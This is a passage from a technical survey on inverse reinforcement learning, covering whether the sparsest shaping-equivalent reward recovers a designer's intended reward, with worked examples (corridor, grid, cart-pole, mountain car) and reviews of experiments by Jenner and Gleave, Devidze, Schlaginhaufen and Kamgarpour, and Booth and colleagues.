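General guarantees for L1 are far more conservative than such direct tests. For random matrices with four times as many rows as columns, Candes and Tao proved that L1 recovers the message exactly when up to 0.036% of the entries have errors, but in their experiments it did so with errors in up to about 34%. A shaping matrix has at most two nonzero entries per row, so it is not random and neither percentage carries over to rewards.

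### What one environment leaves open

The guarantee for the grid assumes that the observer knows the shaping class on all 50,000 transitions. This is realistic for someone who has a shaped reward as program code and wants to remove the shaping, but not for someone who inferred the reward from behaviour in one environment, because such data also permit S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution moves reward among the possible next states without changing its average.

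Under S'-redistribution, the guarantee again covers only the zero reward. S'-redistribution allows any reward on an impossible transition, so two candidate rewards may differ in a single entry. Even if every transition is possible, raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another changes only two entries. The smallest difference between candidates therefore has at most two nonzero entries, which is too few for any nonzero reward to meet the condition. On the slippery floor, for example, the door reward and the equivalent reward of 4 for slipping have one nonzero entry each.

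Skalse and colleagues prove how badly this can affect a reward learned in one environment and used in another. For any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, let each state-action pair whose next-state probabilities differ between the two have an arbitrary target number. Some reward then has the same averages as the true one under the old dynamics, but its average for each of those pairs under the new dynamics is exactly the target number.

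The proof solves two equations for each such pair. Suppose that a forward step next to the door succeeds with probability 0.8 on the old floor and 0.5 on a new one. Let x be the reward for arriving and y the reward for slipping, and choose a target of −10:

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8
0.5x + 0.5y = −10

The solution is x = 8 and y = −28. On the old floor, this reward leads to the same behaviour as the door reward. On the new floor, it gives every attempt to reach the door an average reward of −10. The equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

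The theorem does not show that a learning method would choose such a reward, and a preference for sparsity would rule this one out. But that preference would not settle whether the reward is for arriving or for slipping, and on the new floor the reward of 4 for slipping averages 2 per attempt, compared with 0.5 for the door reward. The theorem also depends on rewards of the form R(s, a, s'). If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S'-redistribution cannot change it, as Skalse and colleagues note. But if the designer pays for arriving, an observer who assumes this form will wrongly predict an average of 0.8 per attempt on the new floor instead of 0.5.

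### Several environments

If the reward does depend only on the state and the action, a second environment can settle most of what remains. Suppose two entropy-regularised experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics. Each policy gives the reward up to an unknown value function, so the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

λ log π1(a | s) + v1(s) − γE1[v1(s')] = λ log π2(a | s) + v2(s) − γE2[v2(s')].

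These are n × m linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v1 and v2. Cao and colleagues show that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this that a computer can carry out, in which the matrix of the equations must have rank 2n − 1. The required rank is one less than 2n because the equations cannot detect a constant added to every reward, which never changes behaviour in a task that does not end.

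The candidates then differ only by a constant, so the sparsest reward comes from subtracting the most common value, as in the one-state example. Any two distinct candidates differ on all n × m entries, so the uniqueness condition covers any reward that is nonzero on fewer than half of them. By contrast, on the grid's feasible transitions, a single environment gave a guarantee for only three entries out of 500.

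In practice, the environments must differ by more than the rank test requires. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two environments pass the test however slightly they differ. If the difference is small, both experts are also nearly optimal for the true reward with its sign reversed. An observer with imperfect data may therefore infer the reversed reward, which leads to very poor behaviour in a third environment. Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the equations' largest singular value to their second smallest, which measures how much the equations amplify errors in the data.

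Villin and colleagues tested how much the choice of environments matters, using random problems with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations in environments that varied widely in similarity, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The loss was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when the learner cycled through ten, and 0.13 when it always chose the most informative of the ten. They also proved that some loss in a new environment may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner gets, because the loss under the new dynamics can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

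In the maze experiments, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert moves at random in an open maze of this kind, which shows that the reward is the same in all the reachable cells. Such demonstrations are evidence for the zero rewards that a sparsity rule would otherwise assume.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Weather is a typical example. A bonus for every sunny day adds the same expected amount to every policy, so no expert's behaviour can reveal it. The sparsest reward would usually omit the bonus, even if the designer had included it.

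A known deadline can replace the second environment, because an expert with two steps left faces a different problem from one with ten. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward does not change over time, a single environment with a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. In deterministic environments, this works if the agent can stay in its starting state and the deadline allows one more step than the agent needs to reach the farthest state. A robot that starts at the far wall of the corridor meets these conditions with a deadline of four steps.

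Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time and look for the one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. This is also a sparsity rule, but it minimizes the number of changes instead of the number of nonzero rewards, so a dense reward that never changes would satisfy it perfectly.

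### When the reward depends on the outcome

For rewards of the form R(s, a, s'), observing behaviour under new dynamics removes less ambiguity. It can rule out S'-redistributions, as when behaviour on both slippery floors distinguishes a reward for arriving from a reward for slipping. But the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to all dynamics, so two rewards that differ by potential shaping lead to the same behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor. At best, then, observing more environments identifies the shaping class, and we still need sparsity to pick a reward within it.

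Even that takes a lot of data, because the full reward has n²m − n unknown entries up to shaping, and each expert's policy provides only n(m − 1) numbers. The 10 by 10 grid would need at least 125 environments, and every jump between cells would have to be possible in some of them. So the guarantee for rewards with up to 497 nonzero entries is mainly useful to someone who already has the reward function.

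Human judgements can avoid the problem if they cover short enough pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares fragments of trajectories and makes more mistakes when the returns are close. If the person compares a single step with no step at all, the probability of preferring the step is exp(βR)/[1 + exp(βR)], where R is the step's reward and β measures how reliable the person is. An observer who knows β can solve this for R. Doing so for every possible transition determines the whole reward function and rules out shaped versions of it, but this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes.

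Changing the discount factor can also make shaping-equivalent rewards lead to different behavior. A shaping term of 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) does not change the optimal policy for an agent with γ = 0.9. For an agent with γ = 0.5, it equals the correct shaping term, 0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s), plus 0.4Φ(s') for each arrival in s', which can change the optimal policy.

In the treasure task with one room, taking the key is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to the first agent and 0.5³ = 0.125 to the second. If both are entropy-regularised with λ = 1, the first takes the key 67% of the time and the second 53%. Under the key reward, both would take it 67% of the time, so the second agent's 53% rate rules out that reward.

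The two agents' behaviour does not determine the reward completely, because the three forced steps involve no choices. Rewards of 0.45, −1.4, 1 and 1 for taking the key and for the three steps after it would produce the same behaviour in both agents. But a single reward of size a, given t steps after taking the key, must satisfy a × 0.9^t = 0.729 and a × 0.5^t = 0.125. The only solution is t = 3 and a = 1, and a penalty for quitting cannot fit both agents. Adding the second discount factor therefore reduces the five rewards tied for sparsest to one, the designer's.

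## Experiments that choose a reward by sparsity

Few researchers have tried to recover a designer's reward by looking for its sparsest equivalent. Jenner and Gleave came closest in 2022, when they obscured known rewards with shaping and then searched for simple equivalents. Other studies have used sparsity for related problems, such as designing rewards that help an agent learn, inferring a reward from limited demonstrations, or detecting when a reward changed.

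### Removing shaping on a grid

Jenner and Gleave wrote two rewards for their 10 by 10 grid. The Goal reward is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. The Path reward favours one diagonal route to the goal. They shaped each reward with each of three potentials: the number of steps to the goal, the negative of that number, and random numbers. They then searched by gradient descent, adjusting a separate potential for every square.

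Shaping of this kind makes the goal hard to identify from the rewards. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9, an agent d steps away earns 0.9 + 0.1d for stepping towards the goal and 0.1d for staying put. In the opposite corner, 18 steps from the goal, these rewards are 2.7 and 1.8, both larger than the original reward of 1 at the goal.

Minimising the L1 cost returned something close to the Goal reward after all three kinds of shaping, and left the unshaped Goal reward largely unchanged. The logarithmic cost gave similar results. The three shaped versions belong to the same class as the original, so an exact search would find the same lowest-cost rewards from any of them, and they don't count as independent tests. Differences between their results only show how well gradient descent worked. The informative result is that the lowest-cost reward it found was close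 to the original.

An open grid makes that result likely. If the Goal reward is 1 for each of the five actions in the corner, including the two that run into a wall, its L1 norm is 5. The advantage-like reward penalises wasted steps in every square, so its L1 norm is about 207 at γ = 0.9. In the three-step corridor, by contrast, the advantage-like reward had less than half the L1 norm of the door reward. The sparsest reward on the grid should also differ slightly from the original, because a reward of 0.9 for arriving or staying in the corner has an L1 norm of only 4.5.

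The Path reward is a harder test because it is not sparse, but Jenner and Gleave still recovered something similar to it from all three shaped versions. The logarithmic cost gave a slightly less symmetric result than the L1 cost.

For example, suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every action in the 19 squares of a staircase between two opposite corners. This reward is nonzero on 95 of the grid's 500 state-action pairs. Giving each staircase square a potential of 1 cancels the rewards for the 34 moves that leave the staircase, but adds a reward of 0.9 for each of the 34 moves onto it. The other 61 rewards fall to 0.9. The L1 norm drops only from 95 to 85.5, and the staircase remains easy to see. Raising the potential of all 19 squares further would increase the norm.

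The Path result shows that a reward can be recovered without being sparse in absolute terms, as long as it is sparser than the rewards equivalent to it under shaping. A method that forced every reward into a few large values would have turned the path reward into a goal reward.

The sparsest reward can recover the designer's path without recovering how the designer expressed it, though. If the designer had instead given a penalty of 1 for every action off the staircase, the reward would have 405 nonzero entries. A potential of −10 in every square adds 1 to every entry, which cancels those penalties and leaves 95 rewards of 1 for being on the staircase. This sparser version marks the right route, but with rewards instead of the designer's penalties.

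The grid results do not single out sparsity either. Jenner and Gleave also tried a smoothness cost, which penalises differences between consecutive rewards, and it also recovered simple rewards in both tasks. They compared the results with the original rewards by eye, using heat maps. The EPIC distance could not have measured success here, because it treats all members of a shaping class as identical. Measuring success would require comparing the rewards directly, transition by transition.

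### Rewards learned from data

Jenner and Gleave had made each hand-shaped reward from a simple one, so each had a simple equivalent. A learned reward may not have one. To find out, they trained reward models for both grid tasks, some on comparisons between pieces of behaviour and others on an expert's demonstrations. They generated all the data by computer from the true rewards.

The models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave concluded that the models had not simply learned complicated but equivalent versions of the true reward.

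Noise can easily dominate the L1 cost. If each of the 500 entries has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors add about 20 to the L1 cost, four times the cost of the Goal reward. Shaping has only 100 potentials to adjust, so it cannot remove most of these errors.

A learned reward can be wrong and still be as sparse as the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict rewards from images of a grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block. The network instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which in that environment happens only when the agent is covering it. The two rules give nearly the same rewards there, so one cannot distinguish them by counting nonzero rewards.

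When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal block from the image, the reward network output a value close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. Agents trained on the learned reward still did about as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly in a grid with an object that made all the goals disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

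### Mountain car

In mountain car, a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories. They first tested hand-shaped versions of the true reward. For two potentials linear in the state, the logarithmic cost recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant added to every step. For a more complicated potential, it still simplified the reward considerably, while the L1 cost seemed to do less well.

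They then trained two reward models, one on synthetic preferences that followed the true reward and one on synthetic preferences that followed the true reward shaped with an optimal value function. The shaping was meant to imitate people who reward progress as well as success. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether sparsity can turn an advantage-like reward back into the designer's.

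Both models became simpler, especially the one trained on shaped preferences. Optimising for sparsity worked better than optimising for smoothness, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise reflects real errors in the models, because their method had produced noise-free curves from hand-shaped rewards.

It is unclear whether the simpler curves were also closer to the designer's reward. The objective covered only expert trajectories like those in the plots, and the sparsest possible curve on those trajectories is a flat line at zero.

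The limited potentials probably explain why the curves did not become flat. A linear potential in mountain car has only three adjustable numbers: a weight for position, a weight for velocity and a constant. These are enough to undo linear shaping but not to cancel rewards that vary from step to step along a whole trajectory. The constant shift in the recovered rewards fits this explanation. A constant potential c adds −(1 − γ)c to every reward, so even a constant can cancel a reward that is the same on most steps.

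A small neural network can represent more complicated potentials, but it may not be able to represent one that changes abruptly enough from one step to the next to cancel a noisy reward. Other explanations are possible, such as an expert who acted differently in similar states or a search that stopped too early. Repeating the experiment with progressively larger networks would help distinguish these explanations. If the curves became flatter as the networks grew, it would mean that the limit on the potential had preserved the reward and that sparsity alone would have erased it.

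Later work has also chosen among equivalent rewards by criteria other than sparsity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action, which gives researchers a definite reward to estimate. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) bases the choice on how the reward will be used.

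### Designing a reward with a limited number of rewarded states

In 2021, Devidze and colleagues started from a known goal-based reward and looked for a new one that would help an agent learn quickly while being nonzero in only a few states. Their experiments therefore show how a designer might modify a sparse reward, but not whether an observer could recover the original.

The experiments measure how informative a reward is by how soon it reveals the best action. For a horizon h, the measure adds up the discounted rewards from the current step and the next h steps, then compares the best action's lead over each alternative in that sum with its lead in the long run. Any shortfall lowers the score, so the highest possible score is zero.

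In the corridor with h = 1, for example, a robot three steps from the door gets no reward within two steps, whether it steps forward or back. The door reward therefore gives stepping forward no lead over stepping back in that time, although the lead is 0.081 in the long run. The advantage-like reward gives stepping forward the full lead of 0.081 on the first step. Devidze and colleagues prove that shaping with the optimal values achieves the highest possible score in every task, but the resulting reward is nonzero in most states.

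Their alternative, ExpRD, allows rewards in the goal states and in at most B other states. It adds these other states one at a time, choosing whichever improves the score most. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original. This condition is weaker than potential shaping, so the new reward may lie outside the original's shaping class.

The test of ExpRD used a 7 by 7 grid divided into four rooms. The original reward was 10 for one of the 196 state-action pairs and zero for the rest. Each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by another, and γ was 0.95. The results were averaged over 40 runs.

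With five extra rewarded states, ExpRD produced a reward that was still sparse and that the agent learned from quickly. Three extra states chosen by the algorithm worked about as well as five that the researchers had picked. A hand-made reward that gave 1 for optimal actions and −1 for other actions in those five states led the agent to a suboptimal policy. ExpRD corrected this while keeping rewards in the same states.

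In the second task, the agent had to pick up a key near one end of a line and then reach a goal at the other end. It failed to learn from the original reward, which rewarded only reaching the goal with the key, but learned much better from the designed rewards. With a budget of five states, ExpRD gave a large reward for picking up the key. Someone who found this reward in the agent's code might conclude that the designer valued the key itself. Since ExpRD can leave the shaping class, searching for the sparsest equivalent of its reward might not recover the original.

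In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) points out that the original reward always satisfies ExpRD's constraints, whichever extra states the algorithm selects. ExpRD rejects it only because other rewards are more informative. Designers therefore have to balance sparsity against ease of learning, and the reward they finally use may be a compromise.

In 2022 the same group had agents design their own rewards during training, and in 2024 it adapted the rewards to what each agent had already learned. In one experiment, learners with different initial policies received different rewards for the same task, so each reward reflected the learner's needs as well as the designer's goal.

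### Limiting the total size of a reward

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives the clearest numerical comparison of sparse and non-sparse preferences. It studied demonstrations in a grid of 36 cells with four actions, where a move succeeds 90% of the time. The true reward was sparse, with 0.5 in two cells and zero in the other 34, whatever the action.

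Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred the reward under two limits on its size. One required the absolute rewards of the 36 cells to add up to at most 1, and the other the squared rewards to add up to at most ½. The true reward lies exactly on both limits, since its absolute values add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its squares to 0.25 + 0.25 = ½. They chose the second limit because the inferred rewards always ended up on the boundary. Both limits therefore built in the true reward's size, which an observer would not normally know.

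The researchers used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 expert trajectories, each 10,000 steps long, and repeated each experiment with ten sets of data. The inferred rewards were much closer to the true reward under the L1 limit than under the L2 limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the L1 limit's preference for sparse rewards.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose an inferred reward has an error of 0.05 in each of the 34 cells that should be zero. These errors add 1.7 to the sum of absolute rewards, which is enough to exceed the L1 limit on its own. They add only 0.085 to the sum of squares, which is well below the L2 limit. The L1 limit therefore restricts small errors spread over many cells much more tightly.

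However, this is weak evidence about choosing the right reward within a shaping class, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour considered only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action, which leaves almost no shaping-equivalent rewards to choose between. For a shaped reward to still depend only on the state, the expected potential of the next cell must be the same for all four actions. If an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, each cell at the edge must have the same potential as its neighbours. Repeating this argument inwards shows that every cell must have the same potential. Shaping can then only add a constant to the reward, and the researchers' measure of error ignores such constants.

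The L1 limit could still help with noise and with another ambiguity, caused by safety constraints. These capped the expert's time in certain cells at a small share, so an expert already at the cap might behave the same way even if those cells had higher rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a choice between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, an entropy-regularised expert takes the better action 88% of the time. If a constraint caps this at 75%, any reward of about 1.10 or more for that action leads to the same behaviour. The L1 limit discourages unnecessary increases in reward, but it does not determine how large the true reward was.

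Knowing in advance which cells have zero reward may help more than a general preference for sparsity. In a separate test with exact data on the expert's behaviour, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allowed rewards only in the 20 cells at the edge of the grid. Their method recovered the true reward almost perfectly and predicted behaviour with the safety constraints removed. When they allowed rewards of any size in all 36 cells, a small error remained.

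### Looking for the fewest changes over time

In 2025, Shehab and colleagues tested their search for the reward with the fewest changes on a grid with 25 cells and five actions, in episodes of 50 steps. They drew an initial reward between 0 and 1 for every cell and action, then changed the rewards at five random times. The maximum size of these changes rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over the episode. They repeated this for ten different reward functions and scored how well the recovered intervals between changes matched the true ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random guessing would average 0.

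| Data | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 trajectories | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 2,000,000 trajectories | 4.1 | 0.881 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 400,000 trajectories | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.393 |

The method found all five changes in every case when given the exact policy or eight million trajectories, but only about one when given 200,000 trajectories. It never found more changes than there were, so limited data made its answer too simple.

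This bias arises because the method accepts any reward that fits the observed policy to within a margin of error, then chooses the one with the fewest changes. Suppose the trajectories are spread evenly over the 25 cells and the expert takes each action about 20% of the time. The formula that Shehab and colleagues use then gives a margin on the logarithm of each action's probability of about 0.14 with 200,000 trajectories and about 0.02 with eight million. The smallest changes in reward were at most 0.1, so the method could easily miss them with the smaller data set.

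The same problem can affect a search for the sparsest reward at a single time. If the data are consistent with a small reward being zero, a preference for sparsity will set it to zero. The resulting reward may be sparser than the designer's only because the observer has too little data. An observer can check for this by adding data and seeing whether the number of nonzero rewards keeps rising.

The scores in the table concern only the timing of the changes, not how close the recovered rewards were to the true ones between changes. Shehab and colleagues also tested whether rewards carried over to grids with new walls or with cells that were hard to leave, and their method came close to the best possible result. But that test assumed instead that the reward at every step combines a small number of fixed patterns. The true reward had two, one for a home cell and one for a water cell. The result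 therefore supports a preference for few patterns, not for few changes or few nonzero rewards.

### How the researchers chose the true rewards

The researchers mostly tested their methods on true rewards that suited them.

| Study | True reward | What the method preferred | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and Gleave | One goal square or a path on the grid | Low L1 or logarithmic cost | Visual comparison |
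| Devidze and colleagues | One rewarded state-action pair in the rooms task | Informative rewards in few states | Speed of learning |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Rewards in 2 of 36 cells | Small L1 size | Distance from the true reward |
| Shehab and colleagues | Five changes in 50 steps | Few changes | Number and timing of changes |

If researchers choose a sparse reward and then search for a sparse reward, success depends mainly on whether the search works and whether the environment contains a misleading alternative. This is a reasonable way to check that an algorithm works, but it cannot show how often the algorithm's assumption is true. Jenner and Gleave's Path reward is a partial exception because it was not sparse, though it still had a simple pattern that was easy to recognise on a heat map.

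A better test would begin with rewards chosen without regard to sparsity, such as random rewards of varying density. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses sparsity as a measure of simplicity and generates rewards in roughly this way. In one version, it chooses a number k between 1 and the total number of transitions, then assigns random rewards to k transitions. Repeating this for many values of k would show how quickly recovery becomes less likely as rewards become denser.

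The theory already gives the two ends of that curve for the 10 by 10 grid with 500 feasible transitions. The sparsest reward must be the original if the original has at most three nonzero entries, and it cannot be the original if the original has more than 400. An experiment could fill in the curve between these numbers. Since the exact search is hard in general, the experiment might have to start with smaller grids.

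Random rewards would still not show what happens with rewards that people write. A second group of tasks should therefore come from designers who do not know about the sparsity rule. They should be free to use time penalties, rewards for progress and rewards for several outcomes. Another team could then add hidden shaping and give only the shaped rewards to the people running the search. The tasks should include short corridors and buildings with a single route to the treasure, where minimising L1 is known to favour rewards other than the designer's.

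The researchers could then compare each recovered reward, and each reward chosen by least squares or smoothness, with the designer's reward on every transition. They should also train agents on the recovered rewards in altered buildings and score their behaviour with the designer's original reward. For rewards inferred from behaviour, the altered buildings should contain transitions missing from the original data, because that is where choosing the wrong one of the equivalent rewards can change what an agent does.

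## Whether designers' intentions take a sparse form

The sparsity rule works only if designers tend to want things that a sparse reward can express. The usual example is a task with a goal, such as reaching a door, and a reward of 1 for getting there. That reward is both sparse (zero in most places) and goal-like (given only for entering certain states), so the two properties are easy to confuse.

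Suppose a driver starts at a junction with 1,001 exits, each of which ends the trip. A thousand lead to safe places and one leads to a quarry. The designer could give a reward of 1 for taking any of the safe exits, which is goal-like but has a thousand nonzero entries. Or the designer could give a penalty of 1 for taking the quarry exit, which has only one nonzero entry but gives the driver no particular place to aim for. The two rewards belong to the same shaping class, as in the one-state example with the alarmed exit, and the penalty is the sparsest reward in that class whichever one the designer wrote.

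### The argument for the rule

The case for choosing the sparsest reward has four steps:

1. Designers care about outcomes, and not about how the agent achieves them.
2. A reward for outcomes is sparse.
3. Shaping such a reward adds nonzero entries.
4. The sparsest representative is therefore the designer's reward.

The first step is standard advice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) condenses the recommendations of two leading textbooks into the rule "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". On the second step, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) states that a reward matching a task's true measure of success is often sparse. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) holds that a task-completion signal could in principle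 be enough in many cases. The third step is true of any reward sparse enough to meet the uniqueness condition.

The argument needs more than "often" or "in many cases", because an observer has to know whether the task at hand is one of those cases. Jenner and Gleave do not rely on the argument. They treat sparsity as one sufficient condition for a readable reward, and suggest showing people several equivalent rewards, each the simplest by a different measure. A dense reward can also be easy to read, for example if it takes one value in one region and another everywhere else.

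### Costs, upkeep and manner

Driving is a hard case for the first premise. Knox and colleagues list its objectives as progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer who wants to save fuel cares about every kilometre, and the passengers' comfort depends on how the car brakes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that these objectives conflict, and that good driving also depends on the region and the weather.

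One reply is that burnt fuel and sick passengers are outcomes too. Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting a penalty for fuel use as part of the true objective but a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane as only a hint about how to drive. This reply keeps the first premise but gives up the second, because an outcome that builds up during a trip requires a reward at every step.

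Shaping can sometimes move such costs into a single step. Suppose a car burns 3, 2 and 4 litres on the three legs of a trip, and the designer charges 1 per litre. If there is no discounting and the state records the fuel used so far, that amount can serve as the potential, with the potential set to zero on arrival. The reward is then −3 + 3 − 0 = 0 on the first leg, −2 + 5 − 3 = 0 on the second, and −4 + 0 − 5 = −9 on the last, so the whole charge falls on the last leg. With γ = 0.99, the same potential leaves small charges of 0.03 and 0.05 on the first two legs.

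Upkeep tasks, where the designer wants some condition to last, raise a similar problem. Booth and colleagues used one called Hungry Thirsty, set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The designers' reward is 1 for every step the agent begins not hungry.

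Booth and colleagues call this reward sparse, and it is nonzero in only two of the 34 states that can occur on a 4 by 4 grid, because the agent can be free of hunger only in the food's corner, either thirsty or not. Yet a successful agent receives it on many of its steps. The reward also has a sparser equivalent, if we ignore the task's time limit. With six actions in each state, the designers' version is nonzero on 12 state-action pairs. Shaping with a potential of 1 on the two rewarded states leaves only two nonzero pairs, which give γ for each successful meal, so the agent is rewarded for eating rather than for the absence of hunger.

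### Graded outcomes

The second premise also assumes that most outcomes are worth nothing. If an agent makes three choices in a row, each between two options, there are eight possible endings. When each history is its own state, as when a program writes a text, there are 14 transitions, of which eight are final. If the designer gives every ending a nonzero grade, the reward is nonzero on more than half of the transitions, even though the agent receives only one nonzero reward per episode.

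A reward that gives a nonzero grade to each of eight endings is never the sparsest in its class. Shaping can subtract the same amount from all eight grades without adding rewards before the end, so subtracting one ending's grade leaves at most seven nonzero entries. If several endings share a grade, subtracting the most common grade leaves even fewer. For an examiner who marks essays from 1 to 10, this would turn the most common mark into zero, higher marks into rewards and lower marks into penalties.

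When every episode has the same length, a defender of the rule can reasonably answer that adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing the designer cares about. But if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the constant changes behaviour unless the reward at the last step compensates for it, as the next two tasks illustrate.

### Cart-pole and mountain car

In cart-pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The usual reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart runs off its track. In mountain car, the usual reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches a flag on the hill. Both rewards are nonzero on every step.

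A constant potential turned the corridor's step penalty into a single reward at the door, and the same method works here. A potential of c/(1 − γ) in every non-terminal state cancels a reward of c on every step.

| Task, with γ = 0.99 | Original reward | Potential | Ordinary step after shaping | Last step after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 per step | 100 | 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 100 = −99 |
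| Mountain car | −1 per step | −100 | −1 − 99 + 100 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 100 = 99 |

The third premise fails in both tasks because shaping removes nearly all of the reward's nonzero entries. Shaping can replace cart-pole's reward for keeping the pole up with a penalty for failure, and mountain car's penalty for each time step with a reward for reaching the goal.

Designers have written both versions of the cart-pole reward. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, which documents the task in a standard software library, gives a default reward of 1 for every step, including the last. An optional setting gives 0 for every step except the one on which the pole falls, which gets −1, as in an earlier implementation by Sutton and Barto. Multiplying this second reward by 99 produces the shaped version in the table, so the two rewards belong to the same shaping class, up to scale. The sparsity rule would therefore identify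 the designer's choice in only one of the two cases.

The match is not quite exact, because Gymnasium also stops each episode after 500 steps. If the time limit counts as a real ending, the potential must be zero there too, and the shaped reward gives a penalty of 99 for reaching the limit with the pole still upright. The fall-only setting has no such penalty. Discounted to the start of the episode at γ = 0.99, the penalty is only about 0.66, so the difference is small.

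Without discounting, the two rewards are no longer equivalent, because no finite potential can cancel the reward of 1 per step. The fall-only reward totals −1 whether the pole falls on step 10 or step 400. Suppose one policy always drops the pole on step 499, and another drops it on step 10 half the time and otherwise reaches the limit of 500. The first policy has the higher average total under the per-step reward, 499 against 255, but the second has the higher average under the fall-only reward, −0.5 against −1. At γ = 0.99, the first policy scores higher under both rewards.

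Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* explains that each step is penalised because the goal is to reach the flag as quickly as possible. The sparse version gives a reward of 99 at the flag and favours speed only through the discount. A reader of that version would correctly infer that the designer wants the car to reach the flag, but not that the designer cares how long it takes.

The sparse version may even serve the designer better when the environment changes. Suppose a new cliff on the left lets the car end the episode by crashing after 20 steps, while reaching the flag takes 100. Under the original charge of 1 per step, crashing is the better policy. Exact shaping preserves this mistake by giving 99 for the crash. If a program instead assigns zero to the new transition, the car heads for the flag. Filling in zeros here produces the behavior the designer presumably wanted, although it produced the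 wrong behavior when the reward was for taking a key.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, another version of the task, combines the two kinds of reward. It gives 100 at the flag and subtracts 0.1 times the square of the action at every step to discourage large forces. If we divide the force into eleven levels, one of them zero, this term penalizes the ten nonzero levels in every state. The reward then has about one zero per state, no more than shaping guarantees for any reward. We therefore learn almost nothing about the designer's reward by counting its zeros, even though its formula is short and easy to understand.

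### What designers write

The published evidence suggests that designers seldom write sparse rewards, even when they measure success by a sparse standard. In 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping and thought two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to steer straight, overtake or stay in lane, for example. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, eight had shaped rewards, and none of the eight described which part was shaping and which was the true reward.

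Finding the sparsest equivalent of such a reward would probably not reveal the designer's aim, because little of this shaping came from a potential. Removing potential-based shaping would not remove a penalty for changing lanes, for instance. Some of the rewards were also plainly not what their authors wanted. Knox and colleagues could compare two trips under nine of the reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. All eight authors who described how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

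Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to train an agent for a task called Hungry Thirsty. The participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task's own measure of success, written as a reward, but 97% of the participants still added shaping.

The final rewards were often wrong as well as dense, and in 53% of cases they led to the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

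Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of rating how good each situation is, which they observed in 83% of participants. Such ratings resemble the values of states or the merits of actions, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Only 30% remarked on how rewards would accumulate.

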